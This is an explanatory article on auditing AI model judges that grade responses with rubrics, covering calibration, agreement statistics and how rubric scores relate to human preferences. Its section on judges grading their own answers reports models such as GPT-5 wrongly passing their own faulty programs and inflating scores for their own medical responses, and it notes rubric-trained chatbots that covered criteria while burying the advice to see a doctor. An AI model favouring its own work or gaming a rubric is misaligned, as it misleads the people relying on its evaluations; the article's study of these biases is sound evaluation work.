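r = average of (judge's score − judge's mean) × (human score − human mean) / (judge's standard deviation × human standard deviation)

Taking 150 points off every essay leaves the correlation, r, unchanged. Llama 4 Maverick and Sonnet 4.6 both have a correlation of 0.53 with the human scores, but Sonnet scores the essays 149 points lower on average. Kappa does fall when a judge is too severe or too lenient, but it doesn't show which.

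Trained people differ far less in severity than the judges do. On four sets of American school essays, the two human raters' average scores differed by no more than 1% of the score range, while the eleven judges' averages spread over 15% to 33% of it. Even after adjusting for the wider spread expected among eleven judges than between two people, the judges' severity varied 8 to 15 times as much.

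The judges did much better at ranking the essays. Depending on the set, the best judge's correlation with one trained rater was 0.51 to 0.69, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 between the two trained raters. One of these judges could therefore rank a class reasonably well while giving most of the students failing scores.

The Brazilian human scores come from unnamed graders at essay-correction websites. If those graders were generous, the judges look harsher than they are. The 219-point range between judges doesn't depend on how generous the graders were.

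### What calibration fixes and repetition doesn't

The simplest calibration is to have the judge grade some essays that people have already scored, work out the average gap between the two sets of scores, and adjust the judge's later scores by that amount. Sunkavalli tried this and two more flexible methods on essays held back for testing. The error is the root-mean-square difference from the human score, averaged over the judges.

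| Calibration | Error in points |
|---|---|
| None | 191 |
| Average gap, from 10 essays | 167 |
| Average gap, from 30 essays | 162 |
| Average gap, from 100 essays | 160 |
| Average gap and spread, from 100 essays | 154 |
| Matching the whole distribution of scores, from 100 essays | 178 |

Ten essays gave most of the benefit. The most flexible method did worse than the simplest, probably because 100 essays are too few to fit it.

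Calibration matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After calibration on 100 essays, it wrongly failed only 10%, but the share it wrongly passed rose from 1% to 16%. About a quarter of its decisions were still wrong, which Sunkavalli considers too many for any of these judges to decide alone which essays pass.

Adding a constant can't correct a judge that overrates one essay and underrates another. It also works poorly if a judge's severity depends on the quality of the essay. On two of the four American sets, all the judges were harsher towards better essays, relative to a trained rater. On another set the pattern was mostly reversed.

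Repeated grading targets a different part of the error. If a judge grades each essay k times and averages the results,

expected squared error = (average gap)² + lasting disagreement about particular essays + run-to-run variation / k

Averaging more runs reduces only the run-to-run variation. In the audit, this was 7.8% of the total variation in scores, while differences in severity between judges were 16.7% and their disagreements about particular essays were 14.3%. One or two runs already gave stable scores. Even with three runs, the best judge's scores were further from one trained rater's than the second trained rater's were on three of the four American sets. Averaging more runs would have made the judge's scores steadier but no more accurate.

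### Does the order of severity survive a new wording?

Sunkavalli also had the judges grade with a paraphrased guide, to see whether the harshest judges stayed the harshest. In Portuguese they mostly did, with a Kendall's rank correlation of 0.89 between the two rankings by harshness, above the 0.8 the study had set as its criterion. In English the correlation was only 0.56, which means more than a fifth of the pairs of judges swapped places.

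The English result may look worse than it is. On the American set for which the paper reports the spread under both wordings, nine of the 11 judges differed by at most 7% of the score range, so small shifts could reorder them. The overall spread was fairly stable, at 33% of the range with the original guide and 26% with the paraphrase. Still, knowing which judge was harshest with the original was of limited use with the paraphrase, so a correction for severity should come from essays graded with the exact wording the judge will use.

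### Which criteria judges misapply

Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RUBRICEVAL*, tested judges on 3,486 yes/no verdicts about whether a response had followed a particular instruction. The table shows accuracy for some of their 13 kinds of criteria:

| Criterion | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b | GPT-4o | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 77.5% | 86.2% | 71.2% | 81.4% |
| Staying on topic | 72.9% | 83.5% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
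| Keeping to a role or persona | 71.1% | 81.6% | 72.0% | 77.6% |
| Meeting a quality requirement | 74.8% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 75.2% |
| Completing the task | 73.5% | 86.6% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| Putting things in the right order | 80.0% | 94.7% | 61.3% | 89.3% |

Most of the judges had difficulty with criteria about topic, persona and general quality, probably because these leave a lot to interpretation. Checking order was gpt-oss-120b's best category and GPT-4o's worst, so we can't assume that a criterion that suits one judge will suit another. Pan and colleagues suggest checking format requirements with ordinary software where possible.

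The test labels came mostly from models. Four judges graded each criterion, and two more models settled the cases on which those four still disagreed. People who checked 160 of the labels agreed with 85.0% of them (a kappa of 0.70), so a judge that scores 86% is close to the limit of what the test can measure. The test also leaves out criteria on which the four judges agreed immediately, so accuracy on ordinary criteria should be higher.

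In Pan and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 was right 82.2% of the time when it graded one criterion per request and 70.4% when it graded the whole list, with "met" and "not met" cases weighted equally. Rao and Callison-Burch found almost no average difference between the two methods. Pan and colleagues kept only criteria that had caused disagreement when judges read the whole list, and took the easier labels from judges grading one criterion at a time. Both choices favour separate requests, so the 12-point gap is probably larger than it would be for rubrics in general.

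On the 506 cases in this study that people had labelled, the four judges' verdict was correct 96.6% of the time when they all agreed (kappa 0.93). When they disagreed, the majority was correct only 69.5% of the time (kappa 0.39). This looks very different from the shared errors on the ordered scales, perhaps because an instruction such as "list three causes" leaves less room for a shared misreading than a choice between 3 and 4 for fluency. Disagreement among judges is a good reason to ask a person, but how far to trust their agreement depends on the criterion.

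The choice of judge can also change a model's published score. For the same set of responses, GPT-5.1 marked 55% of the requirements as satisfied and GPT-4o marked 80%. When the judges graded one criterion at a time and explained their reasoning first, the scores ranged from 62% to 74%.

### Judges grading their own answers

A judge may be too generous towards responses that it wrote itself. Pombal and colleagues measured this by looking only at criteria that a response had failed:

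self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes / average share for unrelated models' failures

A ratio of 1 means no preference. Dividing by the rate for unrelated models keeps a judge that is lenient towards all models from appearing biased towards itself.

Two of the benchmarks have criteria that a computer can check, so the correct verdict is known. On IFEval, which has simple instructions such as "use no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most were too close to 1 for the difference to be statistically clear. On LiveCodeBench, where judges decided whether a program would pass each test, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20, although 97% of its verdicts were correct, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 1.8.

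GPT-5's ratio could arise without GPT-5 recognising and protecting its own work, because a model that misunderstands a programming problem may write a faulty program and then approve it for the same reason. Pombal and colleagues compared programs of similar difficulty, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty groups. General difficulty is therefore an unlikely explanation, but a misunderstanding peculiar to GPT-5 would still produce the result. Under either explanation, GPT-5's score for its own programs would be too high.

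On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own responses about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, and the small model Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. The two Llama judges showed no such preference. Scores were compared with a majority vote of five models, so GPT-5 could sometimes have been right when the majority was wrong. The bias was stronger on negative criteria and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals.

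A panel of judges from different companies reduced the bias on IFEval but did not remove it. When two chatbots have close scores, the simplest precaution is to use a judge unrelated to both.

### Models compared with non-experts

Model judges are usually compared with experts, but many projects would otherwise hire people without special training. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with such people. Three administrative assistants graded school essays, and three research assistants with at most introductory biology graded answers to specialised biology questions. Everyone used the experts' rubric.

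On the essays, GPT-4.1's scores were closer on average to the expert score than the non-experts' were, by about 3% of the scale, a statistically significant difference. In biology, GPT-4.1 was closer by 5.3% in a plain comparison, but after adjusting for differences between individual graders, the gap fell to 1.5% and was no longer significant. Grading 47 essays took a person five hours and cost $300, while GPT-4.1 took ten seconds and cost 19 cents.

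Dev and colleagues describe their study, which had three people per task, as a pilot. They don't report kappa, which matters because a grader who gives every essay a middling score can still have a small average error.

The report recommends giving the judge the complete rubric in a single prompt. Having a model break the rubric into weighted sub-criteria barely changed GPT-4.1's error on the essays, but raised it from 10% to 24% of the scale on a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. The sub-criteria and weights came from a model and synthetic data, so the result is weak evidence about analytic rubrics written by experts.

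### How much raw agreement can overstate

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compares raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks. The judges chose the better of two responses and didn't use multi-aspect rubrics, but the same statistics apply. On MT-Bench, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, raw agreement was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, agreed with people 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of 0.51.

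Chance agreement, which the paper gives as the reason for this gap, explains only part of it. With three equally common verdicts (first, second or tie), chance agreement is one third, and raw agreement of 84.9% would give a kappa of about 0.77. The rest of the gap probably arises because the raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called ties, while the kappa includes them. A report should therefore say which items each statistic covers.

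Measured agreement also depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 had almost the same raw agreement on MT-Bench, 84.1% and 84.8%. On JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct, their kappas were 0.28 and 0.88. Norman and colleagues recommend testing a judge on at least two benchmarks, one for preferences and one for correctness.

Some judges were consistent but biased. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 for consistency across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, yet it favoured one of the two positions about 69% of the time.

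### Checking a rubric and grader before use

There is no good way to check a judge's accuracy without labels from people or some other trusted source. One popular shortcut is KR-20, a statistic that measures how consistently a set of yes/no criteria ranks the responses. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) reports a KR-20 of 0.522 for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. The value depended mainly on how much the responses differed in quality, so it couldn't show how accurate the judge was.

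The following procedure takes some expert time, but most of it is reusable:

1. Collect about 100 responses like those the judge will grade, including some bad ones. A criterion that every response meets can't be tested.
2. Have at least two experts grade them independently, using exactly the text that the judge will receive. Let them mark cases where either verdict would be reasonable. Their agreement on each criterion is the human baseline.
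3. Discuss the largest disagreements, fix the wording, and have the experts grade again where it changed.
4. Run the judge and report raw agreement, kappa and the counts for each criterion. Report separately how often it accepts something that is missing and how often it rejects something that is there. Zhu's judge accepted 10.4% of the missing elements but rejected only 0.1% of those present, so its scores were too high. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, which is a manageable amount of rewriting.
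5. Compare the judge's average score with the experts'. If it is too severe or too lenient, calculate the correction from half of the responses and test it on the other half.
6. Run the judge again with the same wording, then with a paraphrase. If the paraphrase changes many more verdicts than the repeat run did, find the criteria responsible.
7. If the judge will grade responses from its own model family, have an unrelated judge grade them as well.
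8. Use the judge alone only for criteria on which it agrees with the experts about as well as they agree with each other. Give the rest to people, or to software if they are simple checks of length or format.
9. Keep the graded responses and run the judge on them again after every model update. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the Brazilian essay scores by 133 points on average. In Sunkavalli's tests, 20 essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest, a shift of 19 points, needed about 100.

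## Do rubric scores agree with people's preferences?

A rubric predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring of two responses. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) treats equal scores as a tie. The two Lisbon tours tie when the weights are equal.

Researchers count such ties in different ways, and the choice can change the result a lot. Suppose people picked a winner in each of 100 pairs. The rubric score is higher for that winner in 48 pairs, higher for the other response in 22, and tied in 30.

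| Treatment of the 30 ties | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count them as misses | 48/100 = 48% |
| Give half credit | 63/100 = 63% |
| Leave them out | 48/70 = 69% |

The first treatment makes this rubric look worse than guessing, although the rubric agrees with people's preferences in more than two thirds of the pairs where it scores one response higher than the other.

People also judge some answers to be equally good. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), eight people compared 96 pairs of answers and called 39 of them ties. In 41 of the other 57 pairs (72%), a model judge's correctness scores favoured the answer that people preferred. This figure excludes the ties, and its 95% confidence interval is wide, from 59% to 82%, because there were so few comparisons.

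### Why the prediction can fail

A wrong prediction can have at least six causes, and they need different remedies:

| Cause | Lisbon example |
|---|---|
| The rubric leaves out an aspect | Readers prefer the tour with free entry, but no criterion covers cost. |
| People weigh the aspects differently | The rubric gives the route 3 points, but readers care about it more than anything else. |
| The scores are too coarse | Both tours meet "the tone is warm", but one is much warmer. |
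| The grader makes a mistake | The judge overlooks a staircase. |
| People disagree | One reader can't manage stairs, and another mostly wants correct opening hours. |
| Comparing changes what people notice | Nobody misses the benches in A until they see them in B. |

A better list or better weights can fix the first two causes. In the earlier example, raising two weights by one point each was enough to make B the winner. More levels help with the third cause, and a better grader helps with the fourth. No rubric can fix the fifth, because a single score can't match the preferences of two people who want opposite things.

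Coarse scores are a particular problem when a model judge sees one response at a time, because most responses look good on their own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs of responses with one already labelled as better. The better responses nearly always got high scores, often above 8 out of 10, but two of the judges also gave the worse ones an average of between 7 and 8. When the judges rated the same response ten times, they gave a score other than their most frequent one at least a fifth of the time, which is enough to reverse a small difference between two responses.

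The sixth cause is harder to deal with, because a person comparing two responses may not be applying any fixed standard. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that model judges' scores often conflicted with their own choices between the same responses, especially in its harder set. The human evaluators were also inconsistent, and sometimes preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. Scores can't match all three preferences, because A would have to score higher than itself. Any rubric that scores responses one by one will therefore get at least one of those pairs wrong, however good its criteria are.

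### Ratings and choices for the same responses

The most direct way to study this is to collect both scores and preferences for the same pairs of responses. Bansal, Dang and Grover (*Peering Through Preferences*, 2023) had people and GPT-3.5-Turbo rate individual responses from 1 to 7, considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. They separately collected choices between pairs of the same responses, with "equal" as an option, and checked whether the higher-rated response was also the chosen one.

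| Result | People (500 pairs) | GPT-3.5-Turbo (42,000 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict from ratings and choices | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

The paper reports that people's ratings and choices disagree on about 60% of pairs. Most of these disagreements are a tie in one format and a winner in the other, which is a much milder conflict than opposite winners. But agreement was still weak. Ratings and choices matched on 40.6% of pairs, and they would have matched on about 33% if they had been unrelated, so kappa is only 0.11. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same one only about two thirds of the time.

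Ordinary disagreement between people probably explains much of this. When Bansal and colleagues compared one person's choices with the majority of three others, agreement was 62.7%, with half credit when only one side said "equal". The ratings differed by about one point on average. Whether people compare responses or rate them separately also seems to matter. In one example, the people who compared two responses liked the denser one and found the other dull, while the people who rated them separately marked the dense one down for its density and for not following the instructions.

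The feedback format also affected which version of a chatbot looked better. The researchers trained two reward models, which predict how much people will like a response, one on ratings and the other on choices between responses. They used each to pick the best of 64 responses from a small chatbot, and people compared the picks with answers from an older OpenAI model. When people chose directly between the two, the choice-trained model raised the chatbot's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively. A team that trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate its progress.

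A year later, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found much closer agreement in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, which published preferences that annotators had given alongside the original HelpSteer2 ratings. Each annotator saw a prompt with two responses, rated both on the five HelpSteer2 aspects, and then said which was better and by how much. The strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness scores. In 93.4% of the strong preferences, the helpfulness scores differed by 3 or 4 points on the five-point scale.

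Differences in method explain much of the contrast with the 2023 result. The HelpSteer2 annotators could see both responses while rating them, so their ratings were already partly comparisons. They then chose a winner straight afterwards, when contradicting their own scores would have felt odd. The researchers also averaged only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those three differed widely. This cleaning raised the quadratic-weighted kappa between annotators from 0.49 to 0.84. The correlation of 0.90 is therefore close to the best case. It also involves only helpfulness, which is nearly an overall score in itself, so it doesn't show that a sum of separate aspects would match preferences as closely.

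Even in this best case, when two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them 45.5% of the time. Wang and colleagues had expected this, since two responses can both deserve a 3 without being equally good. Some of these preferences may have arisen because annotators couldn't rate two valid responses as equal, but annotators who chose only because they had to would often have disagreed with each other.

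Ratings and preferences worked about equally well for training reward models. On RewardBench, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0, and the best trained only on preferences scored 92.7. A model trained on both scored 94.1, so the two apparently contain slightly different information.

More recent evidence suggests that small preferences are hard to predict because people don't hold them steadily. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response again 73.9% of the time when they had first called it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had called it "slightly better". The changed answers weren't necessarily reversals, because people could also choose "about the same". The researchers then tested their models only on the "much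 better" pairs. That is sensible, but comparisons of preference accuracy across studies need to account for which studies removed the close calls.

### What experts chose between research reports

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* is one of the larger tests of whether rubrics can predict expert choices. Three of its 16 experts judged each pair of reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. To make the pairs hard, people and a model had first filtered out reports with obvious errors and kept the best two for each question. The experts could not declare a tie, and the guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair.

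The researchers then trained a model to write a rubric for each question. A rubric earned +1 if the report the experts preferred got the higher score, and −1 otherwise. A second reward came from a model that rated the rubric itself. The table shows accuracy on the 10% of pairs held out for testing. The model is Qwen3-30B-A3B unless otherwise noted.

| Method | Preference accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
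| No rubric, each report scored separately | 54.0% |
| No rubric, both reports compared | 54.5% |
| Rubric for each question, no training | 58.5% |
| Rubric for each question, written by GPT-5 | 60.8% |
| Trained to imitate GPT-5's rubrics | 59.6% |
| Trained with the preference reward | 64.8% |
| Trained with both rewards | 65.7% |

With fewer than 600 test pairs, each figure has a margin of error of roughly ±4 points, so the last two rows are statistically indistinguishable. The gain from preference training is more convincing, and a smaller model showed a similar gain.

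The general rubric may be slightly better than its accuracy indicates, because the accuracy formula counts ties as misses and the preferred reports did score a little higher on average with that rubric. Still, criteria general enough to apply to every report did little to help choose between two good ones.

The experts agreed with each other 71.4% of the time. This is a practical ceiling for these figures, because a method that agrees with them about that often does as well as another expert would.

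A method can still exceed it, since the test labels are majority votes. How far depends on how the disagreement is spread. Take two extreme cases that would both produce about the same agreement between experts:

| How a large group of experts would vote | Best possible match with a majority of three |
|---|---|
| 83 to 17 on every pair | About 92% |
| All the same way on 43% of pairs, evenly split on the rest | About 71% |

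In the first case, a method that always picked the more popular report would easily beat any single expert. In the second, the results of the split pairs are random, so no method can predict them. The real limit is somewhere in between, and three votes per pair are too few to locate it.

The researchers conclude that the remaining errors come largely from ambiguous pairs, but their own numbers make this doubtful. All three experts agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. If the test pairs are similar, and the learned rubrics did no better than chance on the pairs that split the experts, their overall accuracy of 65.7% implies that they were wrong on about 23% of the unanimous pairs. If they did better than chance on the split pairs, they were wrong on even more of the unanimous ones.

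The experts also agreed with each other more about law and regulation (Fleiss' kappa of 0.50) than about the arts (0.35), so the same accuracy would be more impressive for reports on the arts.

### Judging research plans

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, collected expert preferences and rubric verdicts on the same material. They trained a model to write research plans, and 25 machine learning experts compared its plans with the untrained version's. The comparisons covered 100 research goals, with three experts for each goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of the individual judgements.

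Three model judges also made the comparison. GPT-5-Thinking matched the majority of experts 75.3% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9% and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0%. The judges gave overall preferences rather than rubric totals, so these figures don't measure how well summed criteria predict what experts like.

These figures are also less impressive than they look, because the trained model won so often. All three experts agreed on only 33 goals, and the trained model won 31 of those. If no expert scored the two plans equally, the totals imply that a majority favoured the trained model on about 81 goals. A judge that always picked the trained model would then have agreed with the majority more often than GPT-5 did. But kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be zero for such a judge, and it was 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.27 for Gemini. GPT-5 evidently recognised some of the cases in which the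 experts preferred the other plan.

On individual rubric items, the judges were much stricter than the experts. They agreed with 89% to 98% of the experts' "violated" marks but only 22% to 49% of their "satisfied" marks. Goel and colleagues think the two groups treated partial fulfilment differently, and noticed that experts tended to accept an item if the plan addressed it at all. A strict judge and a lenient one may therefore rank two plans in opposite orders when one plan covers many items roughly and the other covers fewer items well.

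The experts' own verdicts pointed the same way as their preferences on average. They marked 79.8% of the rubric items as satisfied in the trained model's plans and 73.8% in the untrained model's. Their comparisons on separate aspects were more mixed:

| Aspect | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements | 77.1% |
| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Scientifically sound | 72.5% |
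| Clear to carry out | 43.7% |
| Feasible | 36.4% |

A rubric that gave most of its weight to clarity and feasibility would have favoured the untrained model, against the experts' overall preference. The error would come only from the weights, not from the criteria or the verdicts.

### Why one study found 96% agreement

The 96% pairwise preference agreement that Xie and colleagues report measures how often a person and GPT-4o favor the same response when both grade with the same rubric, so it isn't comparable with the figures between 65% and 75%. To check GPT-4o's verdicts in PointRubric, their benchmark for small judge models, they had one person grade 100 responses, in 50 pairs, against the criteria GPT-4o had used. They then combined each set of verdicts into scores, using the same weights. The same response scored higher in both sets for 48 of the 50 pairs.

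This test compares two rankings calculated from the same rubric, and nobody asked the annotator which response was better. An omitted aspect or a bad weight would affect both rankings equally, so of the six causes in the table above, the test can detect only grading errors.

The test was also easy, because the researchers left out pairs that GPT-4o scored as ties. Many of the responses were also far apart by design, since each prompt in the benchmark has one response written to earn full marks and one written to do badly. The person agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of the verdicts, weighted by importance, and a few different verdicts rarely change the winner when one response leads by several points.

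The audit supports the conclusion that GPT-4o applied these rubrics much as a person would, but it is not evidence that people would like the winning responses more. When a study reports high "preference agreement", it helps to check whether the people chose freely or only filled in the rubric.

### Which should yield when they disagree?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave an early reason to doubt researchers' common assumption that a rubric is wrong wherever it disagrees with people's preferences. They compared the overall scores people gave to responses with the specific errors annotators found in them. The overall scores reflected many kinds of error fairly well but gave too little weight to factual mistakes. When they varied how assertive the responses were, annotators were less likely to notice factual errors in the more assertive ones.

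The second finding is also a warning about rubrics, because a confident tone can mislead a grader in the same way. A rubric score should override a preference about facts only when a person or a program has checked the facts.

Length and formatting influence choices too. In 2024, *Does Style Matter?* adjusted the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMSYS where users vote between anonymous chatbots, to account for the style of the responses. Several models changed places, and length had the largest effect of the features measured. The bias isn't universal, since Bansal and colleagues found no noticeable difference in length between preferred and rejected responses, though theirs were all short. It does seem strong enough to need active prevention. The experts who compared research reports had explicit instructions not to reward length, rich formatting or the number of citations for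 their own sake.

Rubrics often fail to penalise padding too. Goel and colleagues set a 750-word limit after their plans grew much longer in early training. A rubric without a length criterion can therefore favour padding more consistently than people do, because padding eventually bores readers.

When people's preferences disagree with rubric scores, the preferences may be right, because a rubric covers only what its author thought of, while a reader reacts to the whole response. The HelpSteer2 annotators consistently preferred one response in nearly half of the pairs with equal scores, and those preferences were probably not all mistakes. People may have noticed a better example, a clearer order or a more tactful sentence. The medical chatbots mentioned earlier, which were trained on a weighted rubric, wrote answers that covered more criteria but buried the advice to see a doctor. Many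 parents with a feverish baby would have noticed that problem at once.

A preference is also only as good as the position of the person giving it. An annotator in an office may prefer the first Lisbon tour because it is accurate and short, and never think about the stairs. The 78-year-old who has to climb them is a better judge of how much the route matters, but a worse judge than a local guide of whether the opening hours are right. So neither standard should win every time:

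- On facts and safety, a checked rubric verdict should normally prevail, because users often can't see these errors.
- On tone, style and interest, the preferences of the intended users should prevail, and the rubric's author should add or reweight criteria to match.
- On trade-offs, such as two extra stops against an easier walk, users should also decide, provided they know what each response gets wrong.

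The proviso in the last point suggests taking about 30 pairs on which the rubric and the people disagree, showing the same people the rubric's verdicts with the evidence for them, and asking again. If someone switches after learning about the staircase, they lacked that information when they first chose, and the rubric was right. If they still prefer the tour with the staircase, the rubric probably gives the stairs too much weight for them. If they say the staircase isn't there, the judge made a mistake. People may defer to an official-looking verdict, so it helps to include a few wrong verdicts and see whether they object.

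### Writing the rubric after seeing both responses

If comparing draws attention to differences, a rubric could start from those differences. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, describe a method in which a model judge first lists the meaningful differences between two responses. It then writes weighted criteria for that pair, following a fixed set of general principles, and compares the responses on each criterion from −2 (A is much worse) to 2 (A is much better). Software combines the results:

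score = sum of (weight × comparison) / sum of weights

For the Lisbon tours, the judge might write four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 5 | 1 |
| Avoids stairs | 4 | −2 |
| Places to rest | 3 | −1 |
| Keeps to 200 words | 2 | 1 |

The score is (5 − 8 − 3 + 2)/14, or about −0.29, so B wins. With yes/no verdicts and the same weights, the tours would have tied at 7/14. The comparison breaks the tie because it can record that A is much worse on stairs but only a little better on facts. The system also runs every comparison in both orders and declares a tie if the two results conflict.

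Jia and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. Both test sets contain pairs with known winners, and the second consists of human preferences between chatbot responses in Chinese.

| Version | RewardBench v2 | PPE Preference, Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 90.7 | 82.3 |
| Both responses visible, but no list of differences | 88.9 | 80.6 |
| Criteria written from the prompt alone | 86.2 | 75.5 |
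| Each response scored separately | 86.1 | 76.2 |
| Original principles, before tuning | 85.4 | 74.6 |

On the Chinese preferences, comparing the responses beat scoring them separately by about 6 points, and writing criteria with the responses in view beat writing them without the responses by nearly 7. The absolute figures may be a little high, because the researchers used several model judges to help find obvious labelling errors in the Chinese set, and a label that all the judges flagged as an error could sometimes reflect a real human preference.

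Comparing responses doesn't by itself guarantee better agreement. When GPT-5 judged the research reports without a rubric, it matched the experts 59.9% of the time when comparing reports and 60.3% when scoring them separately. The benefit in the Open Rubric System may come from making the judge state the differences and weigh them one at a time.

Criteria written for one pair of responses apply only to that pair, a drawback that accuracy doesn't measure. A score of −0.29 can't be compared with a score from another pair, and the judge could prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as people can. The judge also decides what matters after seeing the answers, so a difference that is easy to describe, such as a table in one response, can become a criterion even if it isn't important. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues had the RubricBench annotators write criteria from the prompt alone. Both approaches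 are defensible, since criteria written from the prompt alone are a fairer account of what the user asked for, while criteria written from the pair are better at predicting which response people choose.

### What tuning to preferences gives up

Both of these recent systems use preferences to improve the rubrics themselves. The report study rewarded rubrics that scored the experts' favourite highest. Jia and colleagues had a model propose changes to their general principles, tested each version on about 2,000 human-labelled pairs, and kept the versions that matched the labels best. This added 5.3 points on RewardBench v2 and 7.7 on the Chinese preferences, as the last row of the table shows. Liang and colleagues used a milder form of the same idea for online retail, learning the weights from preferences.

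Tuning a rubric's weights to match people's preferences is a reasonable way to predict those preferences, but the tuned rubric can no longer serve as an independent check on them. Suppose readers tend to prefer travel plans that sound certain, even when the opening hours are wrong. Tuning would raise the weight of a criterion such as "gives firm recommendations" and lower the weight of accuracy, because that improves the predictions. The rubric's scores would then match readers' preferences more often, but they would do so by favouring confident plans with wrong opening hours.

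Testing on new pairs doesn't reveal the problem. Jia and colleagues kept their tuning pairs separate from all four of their benchmarks, so their results show that the principles work beyond the examples used to choose them. But if the people who labelled the new pairs also like confident answers, a rubric tuned to reward confidence will still agree with them. High agreement on held-out preferences is evidence that a rubric predicts preferences well, but it can't show that those preferences were well founded.

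Testing the rubrics against a different standard is more informative. In the report study, an AI research assistant trained with the learned rubrics scored 49.3 on a separate benchmark, compared with 43.4 for the same system trained with GPT-5's rubrics. The benchmark grades qualities such as depth and instruction following, so the learned rubrics reflected more than the preferences of 16 experts. But a model did the grading, and model judges have some of the same bias toward polished text that people have.

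Tuned rubrics still have one advantage over an ordinary reward model because people can read them. If tuning has added a criterion that rewards confidence, an expert can find and remove it. Jia and colleagues have people review and approve changes to their domain-specific principles, though they tune the general principles automatically.

A team that wants both to predict users' preferences and to have an independent check can keep two lists of criteria. It can use preferences to set the criteria and weights for tone, structure and level of detail. Experts can write the criteria for accuracy and safety, which nobody should adjust to raise agreement with users. If users then often prefer responses that fail the experts' criteria, either the criteria contain a mistake or the responses have a fault that users don't notice. The team can look at the responses to find out which.
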